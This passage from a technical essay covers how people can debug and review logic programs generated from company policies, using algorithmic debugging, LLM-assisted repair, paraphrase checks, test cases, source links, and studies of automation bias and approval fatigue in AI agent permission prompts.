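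Missing answers also take more effort from the expert. The manager can judge a wrong answer by considering one statement about Dora, but to judge whether a list of 60 eligible employees is complete, the manager has to think of everyone who might be missing from it. Caballero and colleagues therefore suggest tracing the wrong answer when a program produces both kinds of error.

Negation as failure can turn a missing answer into a wrong one, or the reverse. For example, the program derived the wrong answer `refused(ben)` only because `eligible(ben)` was missing. A debugger for policy programs therefore has to handle both kinds of error and switch between them during a search.

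### Choosing questions for answer set programs

An answer set program can fail by having no answer set, which leaves no wrong conclusion to trace and no proof tree. Older ASP debuggers then convert the faulty program into a second program whose answer sets are possible explanations, called diagnoses. Even a small program can have many diagnoses, and the programmer has to choose among them.

Shchekotykhin (2015), in *Interactive Query-Based Debugging of ASP Programs*, proposed narrowing them down with questions. His example has five rules, shown here with names in place of his letters:

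```
rota      :- not suspended.    % r1
access    :- rota.             % r2
audit     :- access.           % r3
suspended :- audit.            % r4
:- suspended.                  % r5
```

Suppose these rules describe Ana. If she isn't suspended, she is on the rota, which gives her access to the system. Access leads to an audit, and an audit leads to suspension. But the last line forbids any answer set in which she is suspended, so the program has no answer set.

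The programmer tells the debugger that r5 is correct. The debugger then finds 16 explanations, of which four involve the fewest faults. Each blames one of the other rules for drawing a conclusion that it shouldn't. The four diagnoses differ in what they imply about Ana:

| Faulty rule | On the rota? | Has access? | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | No | No | No |
| r2 | Yes | No | No |
| r3 | Yes | Yes | No |
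| r4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The debugger uses these differences to choose a question. Its simpler strategy, "split-in-half", gives every possible question a score and asks the one with the lowest:

```
score = |diagnoses predicting "yes" − diagnoses predicting "no"|
        + diagnoses predicting neither
```

Asking about the rota or the audit scores 2, because either question separates one diagnosis from the other three. Asking whether Ana should have access scores 0. If the expert says yes, r3 and r4 remain, and asking about the audit distinguishes them. If the expert says no, r1 and r2 remain, and asking about the rota distinguishes them, so two questions are always enough.

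The second strategy uses the probability of each diagnosis to choose the question that should leave the least uncertainty. If past errors suggest a 70% chance that r4 is faulty and a 10% chance for each of the others, the debugger would ask about the audit first. The expected uncertainty after that question is 0.48 bits, compared with 0.63 bits after the question about access. Starting with the audit takes 1.5 questions on average instead of two, because a "yes" identifies r4 without further questions. The records of past corrections that help reviewers set priorities could supply these probabilities.

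The expert also has to say whether a statement must hold in every answer set or only in some. The distinction doesn't matter for a program that should have exactly one answer set, but a scheduling program may have thousands of acceptable rotas. "Ana works on Monday" may be true in some of them and false in others, so a plain yes or no would give the debugger wrong information.

Shchekotykhin's paper describes a prototype but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many questions the method needs on realistic programs or how well experts answer them.

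### When the expert cannot answer

Algorithmic debugging has been available for more than 40 years, but Caballero and colleagues found that it had not yet moved from universities into industry. The practical objections are mostly about the questions the expert has to answer.

Experts don't know every answer, so most of the later debuggers let them skip questions. MacLarty describes a session in which this worked well. The Mercury compiler, a program of more than 300,000 lines, was crashing while it analysed another program. The debugger asked 25 questions, the programmer skipped five of them, and the session took about an hour. The step it identified was only part of a fault spread over several predicates, but it led the programmer to the rest. Skipping can't always work, because the only questions left may be the ones the expert skipped.

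Some questions have no sensible answer because the situation should never have arisen. Suppose the program calculates a contractor's length of service, even though a contractor isn't an employee. The manager can call the question "inadmissible", and the search then turns to the rule that treated the contractor as an employee.

Questions can also be very long. In another of MacLarty's sessions, the first question was more than 1,800 lines long. The programmer marked the part that was wrong, and the debugger traced it back to the step that produced it. The next question was 13 lines long, and the debugger found the bug after the third. Divide-and-query needed seven questions to find the same bug, nearly all of them over 100 lines long. In a leave decision that lists a start date, a duration and a weekly payment, the manager could mark only the payment and go straight to the rule that calculated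 it.

MacLarty concluded that making questions easier is more important than reducing their number. In theory, one question that takes two hours to answer and 120 questions that take a minute each require the same time. But an interruption during the long question may force the expert to start again.

The user can mark certain predicates as trusted, meaning that their rules are correct, and the debugger never asks about them. In the 1,800-line session, the bug was in a trusted part of Mercury's standard library that someone had recently changed. The programmer found it only because the debugger reported the bug in the code that directly called that part. A company that trusts its rules for reading personnel records should withdraw that trust whenever the format of the records changes.

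Drabent thinks the main obstacle is instead that Shapiro's method requires the expert to know exactly what every predicate should conclude in every case, which people rarely do. His example is a predicate that inserts a number into a sorted list. Nobody has decided what it should do with an unsorted list, so the programmer can't say whether its result for one is correct. Forcing the programmer to decide may even lead to a worse program, such as one that wastes time checking whether every list is sorted.

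His solution is an approximate specification, which divides possible conclusions into three groups:

| Conclusion | Example | If the program derives it | If the program doesn't derive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Ana is eligible for leave | Correct | Error |
| Irrelevant | A contractor has eight months of service | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Erroneous | Dora has 14 months of service | Error | Correct |

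To trace a wrong answer, the expert only has to say whether a conclusion is erroneous, and to trace a missing one, whether a required conclusion is absent. Drabent shows that the standard search methods work with these judgements, so nobody has to decide the irrelevant cases.

This answer is convincing for cases that never arise or make no difference, but it doesn't cover cases where the policy is unclear and the result affects someone. If the handbook didn't mention unpaid leave, Dora's length of service would be undecided, but her pay would still depend on it. Someone with authority over the policy would have to decide how to count the leave before the search could continue.

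The last objection is that real Prolog programs are not purely declarative. Some of their behaviour depends on the order in which Prolog tries the rules, or on files and databases that change. Drabent reports that his prototype tools helped him debug the tools themselves, which contain such code, although the method applies only to a program's answers, not the order of its actions. Programs generated from policies should cause less trouble because they are mainly plain rules. But they depend on personnel data, so the company has to save the facts behind each decision. If Dora's record changes before the manager investigates, the debugger may build a different proof tree.

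Drabent also prefers to let people explore the tree themselves rather than answer questions in a fixed order, so they can begin with the easy parts, try out an assumption and go back. He bases this preference on his own experience with prototypes, not on a comparison with other users.

### Giving proof trees to a language model

A language model can take over the expert's role and also repair the program. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, built a system called ABPR that does both. They tested it on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

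The model writes the rule as a Prolog program, and software runs it on the example grids. If a result is wrong, the software records the proof tree, and the model searches the tree for suspicious steps and rewrites the rules involved. The system makes eight attempts in parallel, each with up to nine rounds of repair, and submits two answers.

The proof tree can reveal a misunderstanding that the final result hides. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a program that should determine whether any route connects two points but considers only routes of one or two steps. The result shows only that the program missed a three-step route, but the tree shows that the second rule checks for a direct connection where it should search for another route.

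The experiment tested two of the models under three conditions. In the middle condition, the model could revise its program after seeing wrong outputs and error messages, but received no proof tree.

| Model | First program | Repair without proof trees | Repair with proof trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 85.00% | not reported | 98.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.03% | 49.17% | 56.67% |
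| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.11% | 43.33% | 53.33% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 8.33% | not reported | 30.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 3.75% | not reported | 5.00% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.83% | not reported | 2.50% |

Proof trees helped both Gemini models, by 7.5 and 10 percentage points. More than half of the total improvement on these puzzles came from ordinary feedback, though Qiu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the trees. GPT-5.5 had the most impressive result, but there is no middle condition for it, so it is unclear how much the trees contributed.

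Proof trees made a much larger difference on two sets of puzzles about patterns in a matrix. On one set, another model solved 39.6% of the puzzles with ordinary feedback and 88.6% with proof trees. But when it wrote Python instead of Prolog, it solved 81.6% with ordinary feedback. Much of the trees' benefit may therefore have come from making up for the model's weaker Prolog.

Repair also depended on a reasonable first draft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could barely improve its own programs, but when given first drafts from Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the share of solved ARC tasks from 27.9% to 42.9%. A language model may be able to repair rules that it could not have written.

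### The person as the source of the intended meaning

In the ARC experiment, the example grids defined the intended meaning. The model could misjudge a step in the proof tree, but a bad repair would usually fail on the examples. A new handbook has no such examples unless someone writes them. If a model then decides whether Dora has 14 months of service, there may be nothing outside the model to reveal a wrong answer.

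Mughal and Bilal's *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) is useful for thinking about this loss. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models help decide whether software behaves correctly, and asked what could be used to defend each verdict. That might be a written specification, an earlier version of the program, a person's judgment or only what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies used no specification. Identical verdicts can have different support, so describing a system as "a model acting as judge" doesn't explain why anyone should trust it.

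A model that reads the handbook does have a specification. It can quote the sentence that clearly excludes unpaid leave, and anyone can check the quotation, but its verdict on unclear text depends on its own interpretation. A model that produced the `> 12` rule by misreading the handbook would probably approve Ben's refusal too, so no one would start looking for the faulty rule.

When the handbook doesn't specify how to treat unpaid leave, a personnel manager with the authority to interpret company policy can decide, whereas a model can only predict the company's answer. The decision becomes part of the policy and applies to later versions of the program, so the company should record it. A manager without that authority is also only predicting, and has to pass the question on to someone who has it.

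People also make mistakes, and Shapiro's guarantee fails whenever an answer is wrong. If each answer has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, there is only a 60% chance that all ten answers in a ten-question search are correct. This is a reason to let the model answer the questions that a clear passage settles, quoting the passage each time. The manager would answer the rest and confirm that the rule the search identifies is faulty before anyone changes it.

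Before relying on this arrangement, a company can test it by planting known errors in a copy of the program and counting how often the search finds them. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers more often measure how closely a model's checks resemble existing ones. A model could score well on that measure and still approve Ben's refusal.

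## Presenting rules so that reviewers can spot errors

Reviewers can only catch errors that are visible in the material they are shown. The table below shows the faulty leave rule in seven forms. The rule requires more than 12 months, whereas the handbook has "12+ months". The last row assumes that an earlier version of the rule was correct.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | Errors it exposes | Errors it hides |
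|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rule | `eligible(X) :- full_time(X), tenure_months(X, M), M > 12.` | Wrong limits and conditions, if the reviewer knows the notation | Missing rules and the combined effect of several rules |
| Template English | "X is eligible if X works full time and X's tenure in months is greater than 12." | The same, for more readers | The same |
| Model's paraphrase | "Full-time staff qualify after a year of service." | Gross mistakes, such as the wrong group of people | Exact limits and exceptions |
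| Test case | Full time, 12 months: not eligible | A wrong result in this case | Wrong results in all other cases |
| Scenario | "Ben works full time and completed his twelfth month yesterday. The program refuses him leave." | A wrong result, and sometimes a relevant fact that the vocabulary lacks | Wrong results in all other cases |
| Link to the source | "12+ months" next to `M > 12` | Wrong limits, and sentences that have no rule | Conflicts between distant rules |
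| Summary of a change | "Staff with exactly 12 months lose their eligibility." | Side effects of an edit | Errors that both versions share |

The error in Carla's case is harder to show than the one in Ben's. The program has no rule for part-time employees, so rewording its rules can't reveal the error. A reviewer can find it only by noticing that a handbook sentence has no corresponding rule or by checking a case like Carla's.

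### Formulas and template English

Researchers often describe formal logic as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, which describes what must hold over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag, deciding whether every plan a specification allowed would win, some allowed plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English produced from a template, or decision trees.

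Participants got 45% right on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. They preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore only part of the difficulty, and people also struggled to work out everything that a specification allowed.

They also tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking. A reviewer of the leave rule would make the same mistake by approving it after checking only that Ana gets leave with 18 months. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

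The leave rule is much simpler than these specifications, which contained 17 to 49 symbols, so reviewers should judge it more accurately, but they may still tend to approve it. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers judged whether single sequences of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better than the capture-the-flag players, but they also had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with those that satisfied it.

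One remedy Siu and colleagues propose is to show reviewers several specifications and ask which is right. For the leave rule, the reviewer would see `M > 12` and `M >= 12` together and would have to choose the one that matches "12+ months" instead of approving whatever is on the screen.

### Why a fluent paraphrase can mislead

A language model's paraphrase is the easiest form to read, but it can be less precise than the rule. For instance, someone who read only the comment above the leave rule in AWS's best-practices guide would miss the `> 12` error.

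Vatsa and colleagues used 587 AWS access policies to test how well models' explanations reflect what the policies do. A model explained each policy in English, and a model that saw only this explanation then rebuilt the policy and explained the rebuilt version. A solver compared the original and rebuilt policies, and other software compared the wording of the two explanations.

The explanations were 91 to 96% similar for the reasoning models. The share of rebuilt policies equivalent to the originals varied much more, from 36 to 94%. Grok 3 had the best results on both measures, yet it predicted only 68% of individual access decisions correctly when given the policy. A model can evidently explain a policy well enough for someone to reconstruct it but still apply it poorly.

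The similarity score is also weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. "More than 12 months" and "12 months or more" are almost identical in wording, but Ben qualifies for leave under only one of them. Newer models should do better than Grok 3, but reviewers still can't judge a paraphrase's accuracy by how well it reads.

When a model paraphrases a rule, giving it the rule without the handbook is safer. A model that sees both may repeat the handbook's wording and hide a mismatch between the two.

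### PolicySummarizer

Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, a tool that has a model simplify a formal result and then checks the simplification. Software first works out exactly which files and folders a policy makes accessible and writes them as a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of names. This pattern is often unreadable. For one short policy about songs and lyrics, it had more than 4,000 characters.

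A language model then proposes a shorter pattern, and software counts how many names the two patterns match:

```
similarity = names that both patterns match
             / names that at least one of them matches
```

If the similarity is below a threshold chosen by the user, the tool discards the model's version and shows the exact pattern. Suppose a policy opens 1,000 files, and the short pattern matches 900 of them and 100 others. The similarity is 900/1,100, or about 0.82, so the tool would reject the short pattern at a threshold of 0.95.

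The same threshold would accept a pattern that left out only the payroll file, because 999/1,000 is 0.999. Vatsa and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold of 1.0 when the stakes are high, which requires the patterns to match exactly the same names up to a fixed length.

The check is necessary because the model's pattern had almost nothing in common with the formal result for 27 of 546 AWS policies, even though the researchers kept the best of five attempts. The pattern matched the formal result perfectly for 497 policies.

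To test whether the tool helps people, Vatsa and colleagues recruited 41 unpaid volunteers, a mix of graduate students and current or former software engineers. On average, they rated their experience with AWS at about 3 out of 5. They did each task first with the raw policy code and then with the tool.

In the first task, the policy had a broad statement that opened every storage folder and several restrictive statements that distracted from it. Participants had to list everything the policy opened and name an example outside the folder for reports. In the second task, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests. They had to list the paths that had been added and those that had been removed, and the correct answer to both parts was "none".

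| Question | Correct with raw code | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Name an example outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| List the paths added by the change | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| List the paths removed by the change | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The improvement was statistically significant for every question except the second. Participants also found the work less demanding with the tool (3.3 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale), and 36 of the 41 preferred it. They were also faster with it, but they had already seen the policies once.

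That earlier look could also have improved their accuracy. Vatsa and colleagues estimated its effect from the second question, on which the number of wrong answers fell from 12 to 6. If a second look corrected half of all wrong answers, about 28.5 people would have got the last question right without the tool, compared with the 38 who did with it. The earlier look therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, though the estimate comes from only 12 wrong answers to a different question.

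The policies in that task were equivalent, so the rise from 39% to 93% shows that the tool stops people from seeing changes that aren't there, but not how well they would notice a harmful change. Participants also only had to say what a policy allowed, not whether its owner wanted to allow it, and a company would need to know both. Because the summaries cover only names of files and folders, a reviewer could miss that a policy lets people delete files as well as read them.

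### Judging results instead of rules

With test cases, the reviewer doesn't have to work out what a rule implies. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) evaluated the use of test cases in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. They used Python code, which poses a similar review problem. Fifteen programmers each completed three tasks. In each task, they had to pick the correct program from five that a model had supposedly written, or say that none was correct.

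For one task, participants saw only the programs. For another, they first approved or rejected the results of two test cases, and for the third they supplied the results themselves. In both tasks with test cases, software removed the programs that conflicted with the participants' answers.

| What participants did first | Correct | Mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45 |
| Approved or rejected two test results | 84% | 28 |
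| Supplied two test results | 64% | 30 |

Both versions with tests significantly reduced mental load, but only the one in which participants approved or rejected results significantly improved correctness. Some of that improvement came from having fewer programs left to read, so the study doesn't show how much judging the tests helped by itself.

Supplying results was harder because participants had to work out edge cases. One test asked for the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, approved it, but half of those who supplied their own answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it. In another task, however, everyone rejected both of the wrong results proposed.

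If a reviewer answers incorrectly, the software permanently removes every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip a test. With simulated users who never made mistakes, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct first suggestions by an average of 46 percentage points. Real users would probably see a smaller improvement.

A scenario presents a test case as a short story, like the one about the hospital's patient records. The story can prompt a reviewer to think of facts that the program leaves out. A manager who reads that an employee has been at the company for 14 months may ask whether any of those months were unpaid, but is unlikely to ask this after reading `tenure_months = 14`. But if a model writes the story, it may add a detail that changes the right answer, so the reviewer should also see the facts that the program used.

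The choice of cases matters as much as their form. AWS can automatically generate test scenarios from a policy's definitions. These scenarios could expose Ben's refusal, but they can't include unpaid leave if the policy has no variable for it, so some cases have to come from the handbook or from people who have handled real applications.

### Links to the source and named fields

Reviewers who know the handbook can compare the rules with its sentences. Since February 2026, AWS has let them check its generated rules and variables against references to the original document (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). A "fidelity report" lists numbered statements from the document, each with the rules and variables based on it. AWS designed it for subject experts who don't know formal logic.

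This is the most direct way to find Carla's missing rule, because the sentence about part-time employees would have no rule next to it. It fails if the software also missed that sentence when extracting the statements, so someone should compare the list with the document at least once. A link also shows only which sentence a rule came from, so the reviewer still has to notice that "12+" and `> 12` differ.

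The report also scores coverage and accuracy from 0 to 1. These scores can help a reviewer choose where to start, but a high score doesn't justify ending the review. A policy with 100 statements and one missing rule would probably score well even though Carla would still be refused.

Links can be more detailed. *nl2spec* (2023) translates a sentence into temporal logic through smaller translations, which the user can correct separately. In the leave rule, this approach would link "12+ months" to `M > 12` and "full-time employees" to `full_time(X)`, making the faulty pair easier to see.

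Another option is to put the meaning into a short form with named fields. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this for what-if questions, such as how profit would change if a company spent 15% more on marketing. Each specification states which data to use, what to change, any limits and the goal. Ordinary software then turns it into an interactive chart. People have to review the meaning of these specifications, just as they do with logic programs.

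The researchers first had three models write the interfaces directly as code. Depending on the model, 36 to 82% of the working interfaces misrepresented some part of the question. In one case, GPT-5's interface showed that a company couldn't reach $950,000 in sales and could make at most $933,027. A correct analysis showed that sales of $1,253,612 were possible. The interface looked complete, and the mistake was visible only in the code.

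Specifications were often wrong too, with only 637 of 1,215 (52%) correct at first. Of the 578 faulty ones, 520 ran without an error message. But a reviewer could now see the mistake in a particular field. For a question about transactional emails, for example, the field that should have restricted the data was missing, so the chart covered every email.

Gathani and colleagues also asked the models to find the errors. The models were 64% accurate at judging whether a specification contained an error, and they raised too many false alarms. They were worse at naming the type of error, and reported error types 3 to 23 times as often as people did. So people identified the type of error, and the models repaired it using instructions and worked examples. This reduced faulty specifications from 578 to 238 and raised the share of correct ones to 80%.

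Gathani and colleagues conclude that people should identify errors and models should repair them. Their results support using models for repair better than they support relying on people for diagnosis, because the study reports no repairs based on a model's own diagnosis. The study also used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), and newer ones may be better at diagnosis. The human reviewers also had an advantage because they compared each specification with an agreed answer. Before agreeing on those answers, two of them had disagreed about 179 of the 405 questions. Gathani and colleagues haven't yet tested whether ordinary users can find the errors.

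Repairs also created new errors. In one repair, the model put a condition in the wrong field, so the analysis left out rows it should have kept. A reviewer who corrects one field should therefore see everything that changed.

### Writing the same rule in two languages

Reviewers would have less to read if software could reliably approve some rules. Comparing drafts helps, but it misses mistakes that appear in every draft. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, try to make shared mistakes rarer by having a model write each specification in two languages that require different structures.

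The leave rule can illustrate the idea in a simplified form:

```
% As a condition to meet
eligible(X) :- full_time(X), tenure_months(X, M), M >= 12.

% As an exclusion
eligible(X) :- full_time(X), \+ too_new(X).
too_new(X)  :- tenure_months(X, M), M < 12.
```

The two versions agree as long as the program has a length of service for every full-time employee. A model that mistakenly writes `M > 12` in the first version would repeat the mistake in the second only by writing `M =< 12`. It has to choose again which side of the limit 12 belongs on, and may choose correctly this time.

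In the real system, software builds two small languages for each task. It cuts several draft specifications into fragments and uses them as the languages' building blocks. A solver ensures that both languages can express every draft and that no draft can be converted from one language to the other just by renaming its parts. The model then writes the specification in both languages, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

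Dai and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming tasks. They counted a specification as correct if it allowed the right outputs and rejected the outputs of faulty programs. On the harder set, 50% of the specifications accepted from GPT-5.4 mini were correct, compared with 28% when the most common draft was chosen and 11% with roundtrip checking. Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning reached 69%, compared with 61% and 43% for the same two alternatives.

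The two-language method accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, while choosing the most common draft produced one for 73% and 49%. Much of that extra coverage consisted of wrong specifications, because the initial drafts included a correct one for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones. The two-language method also accepted many wrong specifications. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22% of the time on the easier tasks, compared with 25% for two drafts in one language. On the harder tasks, the rates were 6% with two languages and 10% with one.

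The disagreements may be more useful to reviewers than the approvals. One task asked whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but did not cover an empty word. Of the model's 22 usable ordinary drafts, 13 returned "yes" for an empty word, and only two shared the reading that returns "no". In one of the new languages, eight of ten drafts followed the "no" reading, while in the other all ten followed the "yes" reading. A vote among the ordinary drafts would have chosen "yes" without revealing the ambiguity. The comparison instead lets Dai and colleagues ask the user specifically what should happen when the word is empty.

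### Automation bias

Even a clear presentation won't help if reviewers trust the software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example when a manager approves `> 12` because the model proposed it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the software didn't flag. A manager could overlook Carla's missing rule because the quality report shows no warnings.

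Labels such as "verified" can make errors harder to spot. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for programs that might contain errors. Some faulty programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the error or contained the same error, copied from the program. A precise message such as "no contradictions found" helps a reviewer more than a green tick.

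The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many approval screens also make correcting more work than accepting. In AgenticDomiKnowS, for instance, a person can accept a rule graph without comment but has to explain a rejection. Offering `>=` as a ready-made alternative to `>` would make the correction easier, but it would also make it easier to change a correct rule to a wrong one.

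Explanations do not always help reviewers spot errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than solving the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. These findings favour presenting each rule with a short quotation from the handbook, which the manager can check in seconds, rather than a paragraph arguing that the rule is right.

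A more promising countermeasure is to ask for the reviewer's answer first. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

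The study reports the 38 harmful changes as 7% of the 560 assessments. This understates the risk, because a harmful change was possible only when the pathologist was right at first and the advice was wrong, and many of the assessments did not meet both conditions.

Answering first has a drawback, as the programmers who wrote 3 instead of 0 showed. A sensible compromise is for the manager to decide Ben's case, then see the program's result and the handbook sentence before giving a final answer. If the two answers differ, the manager has a reason to look again, and the system shouldn't remove any rules until the manager has done so.

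### Approval fatigue

A reviewer who reads the first rule carefully may not read the hundredth as carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and can ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests.

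That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The website Hyrax relays Anthropic's finding that human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it uses them to argue for its automatic mode, and the test covered commands rather than policy rules. Still, the decline within a session is a good reason not to ask someone to approve 400 rules in one afternoon.

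Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but people may also read a plan more carefully because it shows what the agent is trying to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval and 31 in which the request was uninformative. The uninformative requests showed commands instead of their effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

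*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that most approval requests in current products show a single line of raw command, which gives users little information. Asking someone to approve `M > 12` without showing that the rule refuses Ben would be the equivalent in a policy pipeline.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that greater transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. A company shouldn't judge its reviewers by how often they approve. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code switched on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

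The most direct remedy is to ask reviewers to check less. Anthropic reports that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do, reduced the number of permission requests by 84%. In a policy pipeline, a solver can similarly reduce requests by identifying edits that leave every decision unchanged. Reviewers would then not have to compare two equivalent policies by eye, a task that 25 of the 41 PolicySummarizer participants got wrong without the tool. This works only if someone has already checked the version being edited, because an edit that leaves every decision unchanged also preserves any existing mistakes.

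Errors planted among the remaining rules can show when a reviewer's attention is fading. If someone catches 14 of 20 planted errors in the first hour but only 6 of 20 in the third, the company should shorten the sessions and have someone review the later rules again. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a shifted limit or a missing exception, and software has to remove them before the program goes into use. Anthropic's test measured attention similarly, with commands already known to be dangerous, but it did not examine whether people stay more alert when they know that some requests are planted.

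## Curating the vocabulary and the source policies

A reviewer can read every rule and still miss a mistake in the terms the rules use. If `tenureMonths` counts the wrong months, the rules for leave, pensions and sabbaticals can all look right but produce wrong decisions. Other mistakes start in the handbook, which may leave out a case or use an undefined term. The person who corrects them needs to know the policy but not necessarily how to read logic.

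### How one wrong term affects many rules

Pipelines often build a whole program on one generated vocabulary. In *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model first writes an ontology, a vocabulary that also records how its concepts relate. The model writes the rules from the ontology, and the facts of each case have to fit its types, so an error in the ontology can affect both the rules and the facts.

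Duplicate terms cause a different problem. Suppose a policy has two variables for length of service, and two correct rules use one each:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
(=> (and isFullTime (>= monthsOfService 24)) eligibleForSabbatical)
```

A full-time employee writes that they have worked at the company for three years. The model that translates the message has to record the 36 months somewhere, and it may choose a different variable each time:

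| Fact recorded | "Eligible for parental leave" | "Eligible for a sabbatical" |
|---|---|---|
| `tenureMonths = 36` | VALID | SATISFIABLE (unknown) |
| `monthsOfService = 36` | SATISFIABLE (unknown) | VALID |
| One merged variable | VALID | VALID |

Each rule works only when the model happens to choose the variable it uses. In Prolog, negation as failure would turn each "unknown" into a refusal. Rules that depend on each other can also become disconnected, for example if one calculates `monthsOfService` from the hiring date but the leave rule tests `tenureMonths`.

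To fix this, AWS recommends deleting `monthsOfService`, changing the rules that used it and giving `tenureMonths` a full description. The deleted variable's description was only "The employee's months of service." The new description of `tenureMonths` includes the conversion of 2 years to 24 months and other phrases for tenure, such as time at the company and seniority.

Merging two variables is right only if the policy treats them as the same thing. Dora had 14 months of employment but only nine of service because of her unpaid leave. If a merged variable counted all 14, the program would wrongly grant her full pay. Her company needs both variables, with descriptions that distinguish them and a rule that subtracts unpaid leave from employment to calculate service.

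### Units, hidden rules and the wrong level of detail

If a description doesn't state a unit, the model may confuse years with months, or record 5% as 5 in one case and 0.05 in another. If a rule requires extra approval for loans above 4% and tests for `interestRate > 4`, a 5% loan recorded as 0.05 would not trigger the rule.

A longer description can introduce an error because it may contain a policy decision. AWS expands the description "Full-time status." by telling the model to set `isFullTime` to true for people who work 40 or more hours a week and false for those who work fewer. If the company's own limit is 35 hours, an employee who works 37 would lose every benefit that depends on `isFullTime`. Someone who read only the rules would not notice the error, so the policy's owner should approve the descriptions too.

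Missing concepts are easiest to find when nothing in the vocabulary fits. AWS's service then returns NO_TRANSLATIONS, and a company that reads these results can see which employee questions its policy doesn't cover. The gap is harder to notice when an existing term almost fits. If an employee mentions 14 months of employment, five of them unpaid, the model can record 14 in `tenureMonths` and omit the fact that five were unpaid.

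Models may also split one concept into several. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had models translate an Australian telecommunications code's provisions on complaints, one passage at a time. The experts' version had 69 terms, while the models' versions had up to 96. Where the experts always used `resolvable15Days`, the models switched between names such as `resolveIn15Days`, `resolvedBy15Days` and `cannotResolveIn15Days`. The last name is especially troublesome because, without a rule defining it as the opposite of the others, the solver would accept a complaint to which both it and one of the others apply.

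Not all the extra terms were mistakes. Some recorded details that the experts had left out, such as a consumer's request for urgent treatment.

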